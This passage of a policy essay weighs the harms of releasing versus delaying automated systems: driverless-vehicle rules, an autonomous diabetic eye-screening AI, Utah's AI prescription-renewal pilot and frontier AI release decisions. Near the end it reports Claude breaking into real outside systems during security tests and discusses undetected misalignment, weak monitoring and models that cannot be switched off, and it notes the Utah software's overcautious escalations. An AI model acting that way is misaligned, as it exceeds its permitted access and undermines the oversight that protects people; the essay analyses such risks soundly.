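| British Act, first aim | Careful and competent driver | Vehicle approval, then an official assessment of how it drives | No |
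| British Act, second aim | Britain's roads without the vehicles | None separately; annual monitoring after release | It can, when ministers decide how strict the principles are |
| UN regulation, 2026 | Competent and careful driver; no unreasonable risk | Safety case, tests and safety management, checked by an approval authority | No |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | No unreasonable risk, by the company's own criteria | A safety case the company writes and certifies | Not in the safety case, but the bill restricts state bans |
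| BUILD America 250 Act (bill) | Human-driven truck or bus | A documented safety case, under a standard not yet written | No |

The SELF DRIVE Act would probably do more than any of the others to prevent cars from being wrongly kept off the road, because it would take the decision away from the states and give most of it to the manufacturer. It would not require anyone to estimate the harm of delay. The same provision would let an unsafe car through as easily as a safe one until NHTSA noticed, so its effect on deaths would depend more on the agency's staff and data than on the words "unreasonable risk".

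### Where the bills stand

Neither bill was law in early December 2026, and both were likely to lapse when the current Congress ends in January. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May, but the full House did not pass it. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the floor vote would be delayed until after the August recess, with existing transport funding due to expire on September 30. By November 6 the House had still not debated the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely with fewer than 20 working days left. His organisation, Transportation for America, opposes the bill, mostly because of how it would spend money on roads.

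The SELF DRIVE Act had made less progress. In June, Peters and colleagues reported that the parties on the responsible committee had not agreed on it, and that the committee's leaders hoped to add it to the larger transport package, which then stalled. The Act's September 30, 2026 deadline for a final rule on crash data has already passed, so Congress would have to rewrite at least that part.

Democrats will control the House from January, and Rick Larsen is expected to chair its transport committee. According to Davis, Larsen wants to start the next negotiations from the BUILD bill, so its trucking provisions could return in 2027. The Trump administration may act first. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, which would bring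 American rules closer to Britain's approach of judging how a vehicle drives.

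## Autonomous AI that screens eyes and renews prescriptions

Britain declined to set a crash rate for self-driving vehicles partly because the first fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. A driverless fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show how often it kills people. A trial of 900 people can show how often a screening test errs, because an expert can check the machine's answer for every patient. The FDA could therefore agree in advance on how accurate IDx-DR had to be. This system, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician reading the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

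### A pass mark set in advance

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours' training photographed the patients' eyes. Expert photographers then took wider images and a scan of the retina, and specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the machine's answers. IDx, the company Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final.

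*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it that the test clears. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but to pass, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with the 2.5% limit on passing by luck that is conventional for drug trials.

Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial showed that the system misses fewer than a quarter of cases but did not show that it misses fewer than 15%.

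Finding even 75% of cases would have been hard for doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard.

### The price of a missed case

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease and 800 do not. That 20% rate is close to the 97 in 500 among trial patients whom the researchers had not recruited for being at high risk.

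| Performance | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% | 50 | 180 |
| Targets | 85% | 82.5% | 30 | 140 |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 |

If one missed case is as bad as *k* needless referrals, a system that just meets the targets does as much harm as 30*k* + 140 needless referrals. Without any screening the harm is 200*k*, so the system is better than no screening if *k* is above about 0.8. Sending all 1,000 patients to a specialist who never missed anything would cause 800 needless visits, so the system is better than that if *k* is below 22. The targets therefore suit anyone who thinks a missed case is between about 0.8 and 22 times as bad as a needless referral.

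Within that range, two separate minimums can give odd results. If a regulator applied the targets strictly, a system with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity would fail. It misses two more cases than a system that barely passes but spares 132 people a needless referral, so rejecting it makes sense only if *k* is above 66. A system with 99% sensitivity and 82% specificity would also fail, although it finds 28 more cases than the barely passing system and makes four more needless referrals. Rejecting that one makes sense only if *k* is below one seventh, so no single value of *k* justifies both rejections.

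A regulator could avoid this by choosing *k* and limiting the total harm. At *k* = 10, the system that barely passes has a total of 440, while the two rejected systems have 328 and 164. But the total depends on how common the disease is, which varies between clinics, whereas sensitivity and specificity can stay roughly the same.

The right value of *k* also depends on which cases the system misses. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the readers also used retinal scans to identify such disease. If the system misses a patient with milder disease, it may catch the disease at next year's screening. It would miss the same person twice only 1.6% of the time if errors in different years were independent, but whatever caused the first miss may well cause another.

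### Patients who never get an exam

Fewer than half of American adults with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. The rest would go without an exam if the AI did not screen them.

Suppose that half of the 200 people with the disease would have seen a specialist who missed nothing, and that everyone now takes the machine's test instead. The machine finds 87 cases among the people who would have gone unexamined and misses 13 among those whom the specialist would have diagnosed. If each new miss counts *w* times as much as each new detection, the machine is an improvement until *w* reaches nearly 7. A system with only 70% sensitivity would find 70 and miss 30, so not deploying it would be a wrongful withholding at *w* = 1 but not at *w* = 4. Clinics could avoid most of the loss by excluding patients who already see a specialist.

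A randomised trial can directly measure the harm of withholding such a system. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an exam by the same AI system during a clinic visit or an ordinary referral with extra education about why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed the exam. Of the 82 people analysed in the referral group, 18 completed an exam within six months.

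The AI flagged 25 people. A specialist's review of the images put its sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies about 10 real cases and 15 false alarms. Because patients were assigned to groups at random, the referral group probably had around 10 cases too, though with numbers this small it could easily have been five or 15. The 18 exams in that group found none. The comparison gives a rough count of the patients there with undiagnosed disease, though it can't identify them.

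Patients whose disease is detected still need treatment. Sixteen of the 25 flagged patients saw an eye specialist within six months. That is slightly fewer visits than the referral group made, but these were all by patients with a positive result. If patients with the disease followed up as often as those with false positives, about six of the 10 young people with the disease saw a specialist.

For adults, the benefit depends heavily on whether patients flagged by the machine follow up with a specialist. If half of all patients attend ordinary exams and only half of those the machine flags follow up, screening 1,000 people by machine gets 87 people with the disease to a specialist, while ordinary referral gets 100 there. The main benefit is then that healthy people avoid a trip. Machine screening gets more people treated only if an immediate result makes them more likely to go. There is some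 evidence that it does. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who got an immediate AI result took up a referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

The trial in young people has other limits. It measured exams and visits, not eyesight, and the FDA had not cleared the system for anyone under 22. Some participants knew the system from an earlier study. Participants showed little algorithm aversion, since 85% of those who had the AI exam said they would choose one again, but they had not seen it make mistakes.

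### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. The eye system had gone through FDA review, but Doctronic's has not. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

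The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

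The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is applied loosely, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a blood test of kidney function is relevant to renewing it. The first list also included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The memorandum proposed removing it and adding checks for blood thinners, including questions about bleeding and a visit to a physician at about day 90. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists one drug as removed, presumably flecainide.

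Doctors' checks of the AI's prescription renewals decrease in three phases. If reviewers find no dangerous renewals, the calculation that "Driving to Safety" applies to fatal crashes gives the highest rate of dangerous renewals still consistent with the evidence.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Highest rate still plausible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
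| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, with phase 1 included |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Falls as reviews accumulate |

A first phase with no dangerous decisions would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Software that made dangerous decisions 1% of the time would make 1,000 of them in 100,000 renewals. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the first phase covers 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would make that evidence stronger.

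### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of those escalations were too cautious.

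For every 1,000 requests, that means about 22 recommended renewals that neither physician approved and about 87 needless escalations. The software errs towards caution about four times as often as it errs towards renewal. That seems sensible, since a needless escalation does a patient little harm if a doctor is available soon, and Doctronic offers a free video visit.

The 97% figure makes the software look slightly better than it is, because the AI needed to satisfy only one of two physicians. Both physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review, and according to its slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a useful human benchmark for consistency, but it doesn't establish accuracy, since two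 doctors can agree and both be wrong.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Every renewal still needed a clinician's approval, so the lack of incidents is only weak evidence of how the software would perform on its own.

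### The physicians' objections

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep refilling without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The head of the American Medical Association raised a similar objection in Fortune (2026), and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards in June. A patient's own doctor may also never hear of a renewal. Doctronic's chief executive told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although the renewal appears in the pharmacy database.

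The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. This answers the worry about the first phase but not about the third, which the pilot is meant to reach.

The state's memorandum replies more convincingly that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with limited review, and in most states a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone. But the state concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency refill is not a way to manage a chronic disease. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors wrongly renew prescriptions,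 so the pilot lacks the most important human benchmark.

Unusually for a regulator, the office also counts the harm of withholding access. In its memorandum, it cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and argues that a safety analysis must weigh the harm that easier access would prevent. It applied this reasoning when it decided not to require a full medical record for every renewal, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and the requirement might have shut many of them out.

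The 125,000 figure is a poor guide to how many lives the pilot could save. Doctronic's chief executive attributes about 30% of nonadherence to difficulty in getting a prescription, a share that includes people who can't afford the drug. People who take their pills also tend to be healthier in other ways. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial, patients who took most of their placebo pills died about half as often as those who did not.

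Utah could measure the benefit as the eye researchers did, by offering AI renewals to a random half of patients whose prescriptions are about to run out and comparing how many in each half go without medicine. If 20% of patients normally went a week without medicine and the offer cut that to 15%, about 900 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

### Who is liable

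The agreement stops the state's licensing division from penalising Doctronic, or the physicians named on its renewals, for letting the AI authorise renewals. It leaves patients' right to sue intact. Doctronic nevertheless stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always be $200. In its memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides list changes to the terms.

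The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because the question has not come before them. The maker of the eye system accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the maker, which can fix errors, a reason to look for them, and it lets a clinic buy the system without taking on liability for the system's diagnoses.

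### Release in steps

A trial could test the eye system thoroughly because its task is narrow enough for errors to be counted. But the system does not check for anything outside that task. In the trial, it did not flag six people with a sign of possible glaucoma, about two of whom probably had the disease, because it was not designed to look for that sign. The task may also expand faster than the evidence. Mello warns of this in Utah, where the state has approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs and has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

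Thresholds are most useful when the system stays the same after the test. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that when the eye system's maker adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study with targets registered in advance. Utah's agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that would allow or block the next phase. One of Doctronic's founders has said the company can tune the software to approve more renewals, now that reviewers have found it overcautious. That may well help patients, but the first phase tested the cautious version. Utah could set a pass mark now, such as a rule that reviewers reject no more than 1% of renewals, and repeat part of the review after each major change.

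Both systems can also leave a case undecided, but this fallback works only if somebody follows up. The eye system reports when its images are too poor, as it did for 33 of 852 patients in the trial. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as good news would miss such cases.

Utah can end its agreement at any time and for any reason, which keeps *H*, the harm from a wrongful approval, small as long as the state learns of the mistake quickly. In the third phase, how quickly it learns depends on the share of renewals that physicians review. If they review 10%, the AI will make 10 dangerous renewals on average by the time they see one, and if they review 5%, it will make 20, however rare such renewals are. Reviewing riskier drugs more often would help. If blood thinners made up 5% of renewals, physicians could check all of those and 5% of the rest for about the same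 effort as checking 10% of everything.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported on October 9 that the state's programme also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's original 12 months ended later that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but there appears to be no public announcement of whether Utah granted it.

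## Release decisions for general-purpose AI models

The eye system does one task, so experts can check its answers and count the errors. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can debug software, explain a contract and advise a chemist. No person does all of this work, so there is no human benchmark for the whole range. The worst possible harms are also on a larger scale than a crash or a missed diagnosis, because a model might help someone build a biological weapon or act on its own in ways its developer cannot stop.

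A driverless fleet that is worse than human drivers kills people at a fairly steady rate, which eventually shows up in the data. Releasing a powerful model brings many near-certain benefits and a small chance of an unprecedented disaster, so somebody has to decide how small that chance must be for release to be acceptable.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* caps the likelihood and severity of harm. It might forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. A *capability threshold* requires extra safeguards for any model with a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

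Developers have mostly used capability thresholds because they can test a capability by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. But the harm from releasing a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well everyone else is prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict and lead developers to withhold a model they should release.

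A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but it requires an estimate of the risk. One suggestion is to split a scenario into steps and have different people estimate each, so that nobody can easily steer the total. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, getting the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each step alone and a 40% chance with the model's help. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.24% to 1.02%, an increase of 0.78 percentage points. If the true chance with help is 35% per step, the increase is 0.28 points. An error of five points at each step makes the added risk look nearly three times as large as it is.

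Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates should only inform decisions, so a company whose estimate is too high might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but would not automatically have to cancel the release.

This is sensible for now, but it makes a threshold less useful. One reason to fix the acceptable risk in advance is that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. If the estimate only informs the decision, the company can still find reasons to distrust it. Koessler and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a company with a high estimate needs a regulator's permission to proceed. That would remove much of the temptation to dismiss the estimate.

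### Where the number could come from

Regulators in other industries have set limits by looking at the risks people already take, as Starr did, by copying one another, or by weighing costs and benefits. Copying gives no clear answer for disasters, because Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, and divides that chance by *N*² for an accident that kills *N* times as many. For 10 million deaths, *N* is a million and the limit is 1 in 100 quadrillion, which is too low for any test to show that an AI model meets it.

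To weigh costs and benefits, shipping regulators used revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $1 billion of revenue, an AI company earning $50 billion a year would be allowed to cause 50 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 of killing 10 million people.

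This method allows a more useful product to carry more risk. But revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it. The method also treats 10 million deaths at once as no worse than 10 million spread over centuries, a view that British and Dutch regulators reject. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally make such choices, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

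### What the safety cases argue

A safety case for a general-purpose model is usually an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that safeguards would prevent the harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early example as practice for obligations it might face later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

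Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers a catastrophe only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

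Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 125. To establish that the risk of catastrophe is what most people would call low, Anthropic also has to show that even a badly misaligned model would probably be unable to cause one.

The harm of withholding a model rarely appears in these arguments. According to Koessler and colleagues, "risk" in this setting normally covers only harm, and benefits matter when somebody chooses how much risk to accept. That works if somebody weighs the benefits at that stage. According to the outline in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. But those benefits are different from what people lose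 each month that a particular model stays unreleased, and a safety case that counted the harm of delay as well as the harm of release would need an estimate of that loss.

### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence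 suggested.

A regulator could take this as support for release only if they needed a best guess rather than confidence. The reassurance also won't last long, because the next model will be more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

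The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. By contrast, an FDA reviewer sees the trial data and doesn't need the drug company's permission to reject the drug.

METR also reached mixed conclusions about a separate risk, that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". In November, with much better access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in November, because it could help other developers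 move faster. That is a real reason for secrecy, and one that drug regulators rarely face, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning.

### Drug-style approval for AI

Carpenter, who traces the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation, has also considered whether AI needs a similar agency. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory experiments combined with a veto. The company has to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, the company responsible for it and most of what could go wrong. For instance, a trial can estimate the chance of liver damage.

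AI models meet these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define because a developer can give a tested model new tools or more training, and it may then do things nobody tested. Many groups might also build models where no regulator can see them. The most serious problem is *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and may not even know what they are. Carpenter thinks imagining scenarios may then be at least as important as estimating their probabilities. One reason is the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

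Some features of drug regulation might still carry over. A drug company has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product, and an AI company nearly always has a next model. Required approval also leads companies to experiment more than they otherwise would. Carpenter thinks approval is more feasible with fewer producers. Carpenter also thinks governments could try parts of it without creating a new FDA, because AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere.

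Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He would also let the government block releases, and even training inside a company, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland (2026) supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects disputed judgment calls because risk assessment is immature, but thinks this is still better than trusting companies to judge their own products.

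### The invisible graveyard again

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who both work at think tanks, fear the opposite error, too much caution. In the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), they note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two driverless car bills. They do not blame all of those deaths on the cars' opponents, but they think earlier adoption would have saved many lives and that excessive caution about AI will create the same "invisible graveyard". They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

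The road example supports a much smaller number of lives saved than 278,000. In the simple version of RAND's early-release scenario, driverless cars save about 7,000 lives in their first seven years, or 2.5% of the 278,000.

Frazier and Thierer also write that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should guide policy. This is good advice for frequent harms, such as bad answers about medicines, because a developer can count them and correct the model. But a rare catastrophe might happen before the developer has any clear results to act on.

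In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) agrees that delay harms people. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He nevertheless wants progress to slow down, which shows that people can agree the benefits are enormous and still disagree about whether to wait.

### A small chance of a very large loss

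Suppose a new model would save *b* lives a month through better diagnosis and faster research, and its developer could wait *m* months to make it safer. Let *d* be the chance that releasing it now leads to a disaster that kills *L* people, and *r* the share of that chance that waiting would remove. Waiting is better when

*wrdL* > *bm*.

Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a month, a disaster would kill 10 million people, and waiting three months to release the model would halve the risk of that disaster. In that case, 3,000 people would die because of the wait. The table shows how many expected deaths the wait would prevent.

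| Chance of disaster if released now (*d*) | Expected deaths prevented by waiting | Better choice at *w* = 1 | Better choice at *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | Release | Wait |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Release | Release |

At *w* = 1, the answer changes when *d* is about 1 in 1,700. By the method in "Driving to Safety", developers would need about 5,000 releases of comparable models without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a disaster is below that. A hundred such releases would only rule out a chance above about 3%. The models would not really be comparable, because each generation can do things the last one could not.

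An error weight of 10 changes only one row, while informed people could easily disagree about *d* by a factor of 100 or more. The moral question of how heavily to weight errors matters a great deal for driverless cars, but it may therefore matter less here than the factual question of how large *d* is.

Averaging over the disagreement doesn't remove the problem. Imagine a regulator who thinks the chance is probably 1 in 100,000 but might be 1 in 100. If she gives the pessimistic figure a 10% chance of being right, the average is about 1 in 1,000 and she should wait. At 5%, the average is about 1 in 2,000 and she should release the model, yet hardly anyone could defend choosing 10% over 5%.

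This reasoning doesn't require waiting forever. If *d* starts at 1 in 1,000 and three months of work halves it, halving it again over another three months would prevent only 2,500 expected deaths, so the developer should release the model after the first three months. If waiting removes none of the risk, it is never worthwhile, however large *d* is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks developers' choices determine much of the risk. If so, *r* matters as much as *d*, and nobody has measured either.

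### Anthropic's pause

That essay, published on November 30, 2026, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. According to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

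*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to other work, including alignment. The delay could lengthen if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful activity. The aim is to make it harder for bad actors to misuse the models.

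Anthropic's existing models remain available, so customers lose only the improvement a newer one would have brought. Many can get a similar improvement from a rival, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as the company's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The remaining harm falls on people who would have gained from discoveries that now come later, and who will probably never know that the delay affected them.

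Rival companies reduce the benefit of delaying a release as well as the harm. If another company releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, Anthropic's pause prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could use this reasoning to justify reckless behaviour on the grounds that it expects the others to be reckless.

Lifland reports that in his group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as progress sped up, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait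 that Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about two months.

Postponing AI's benefits by even two or three days could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If AI will eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a six-week delay postpones that by two and a half days, about 200,000 more people will die. At *w* = 1, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by at least 1 in 39,000. For a disaster that kills 10 million, it would have to lower the chance by about 2 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a six-week delay.

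Postponing danger by a few days is worth little in itself, so the case for the delay depends on whether work done during it makes the next model safer. Anthropic could publish the alignment and security standard the model has to meet in January and report what changed in the meantime. Lifland doubts that anyone is close to making much more powerful systems safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

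### When an incident makes the news

Before the November delay, Anthropic had already paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on that pause in September and noted that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and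 found no others as serious. It notified everyone affected by the four break-ins. If its November pause delays a cure, it will not be able to notify the patients harmed, because nobody will be able to identify them.

Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Near misses like these can show how a model behaves before it does serious harm, as illegal passes of school buses do for robotaxis. A strong reaction to a minor breach is therefore reasonable if it leads people to count similar events and fix the cause. But the count is not enough to calculate *d*, because nobody knows what share of break-ins could grow into a catastrophe.

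The incentives also differ from those at the FDA, because an AI company earns money from every model it releases. The worst harm from release is as unseen as the harm from delay, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. A company might therefore release a model too quickly and still overreact to a small incident that makes the news.

### Where drugs and cars stop being a guide

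Every copy of an AI model shares the same flaws, so many copies could fail at once in response to the same event. A bad drug harms patients more or less independently, and the number of injuries grows with the number of people who take it. Driverless cars can also fail together after a bad software update, but each car can only hit people and objects near it.

A developer can switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers faster than regulators can withdraw a drug. For many ordinary harms, this keeps *H* low and favours early release. But if a thief has copied the weights or the developer has published them, the developer cannot switch off the copies that other people run. Switching off the model also would not stop an epidemic that it had already helped someone start.

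Misuse also weakens the case for releasing general-purpose models in steps, an approach that works well for the eye system and small robotaxi fleets. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a deadly attack. A pilot with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million would include about 100. The pilot is safer, but it would probably go smoothly even if the model were extremely dangerous when misused. To learn about that danger, the developer has to pay experts to act as attackers.

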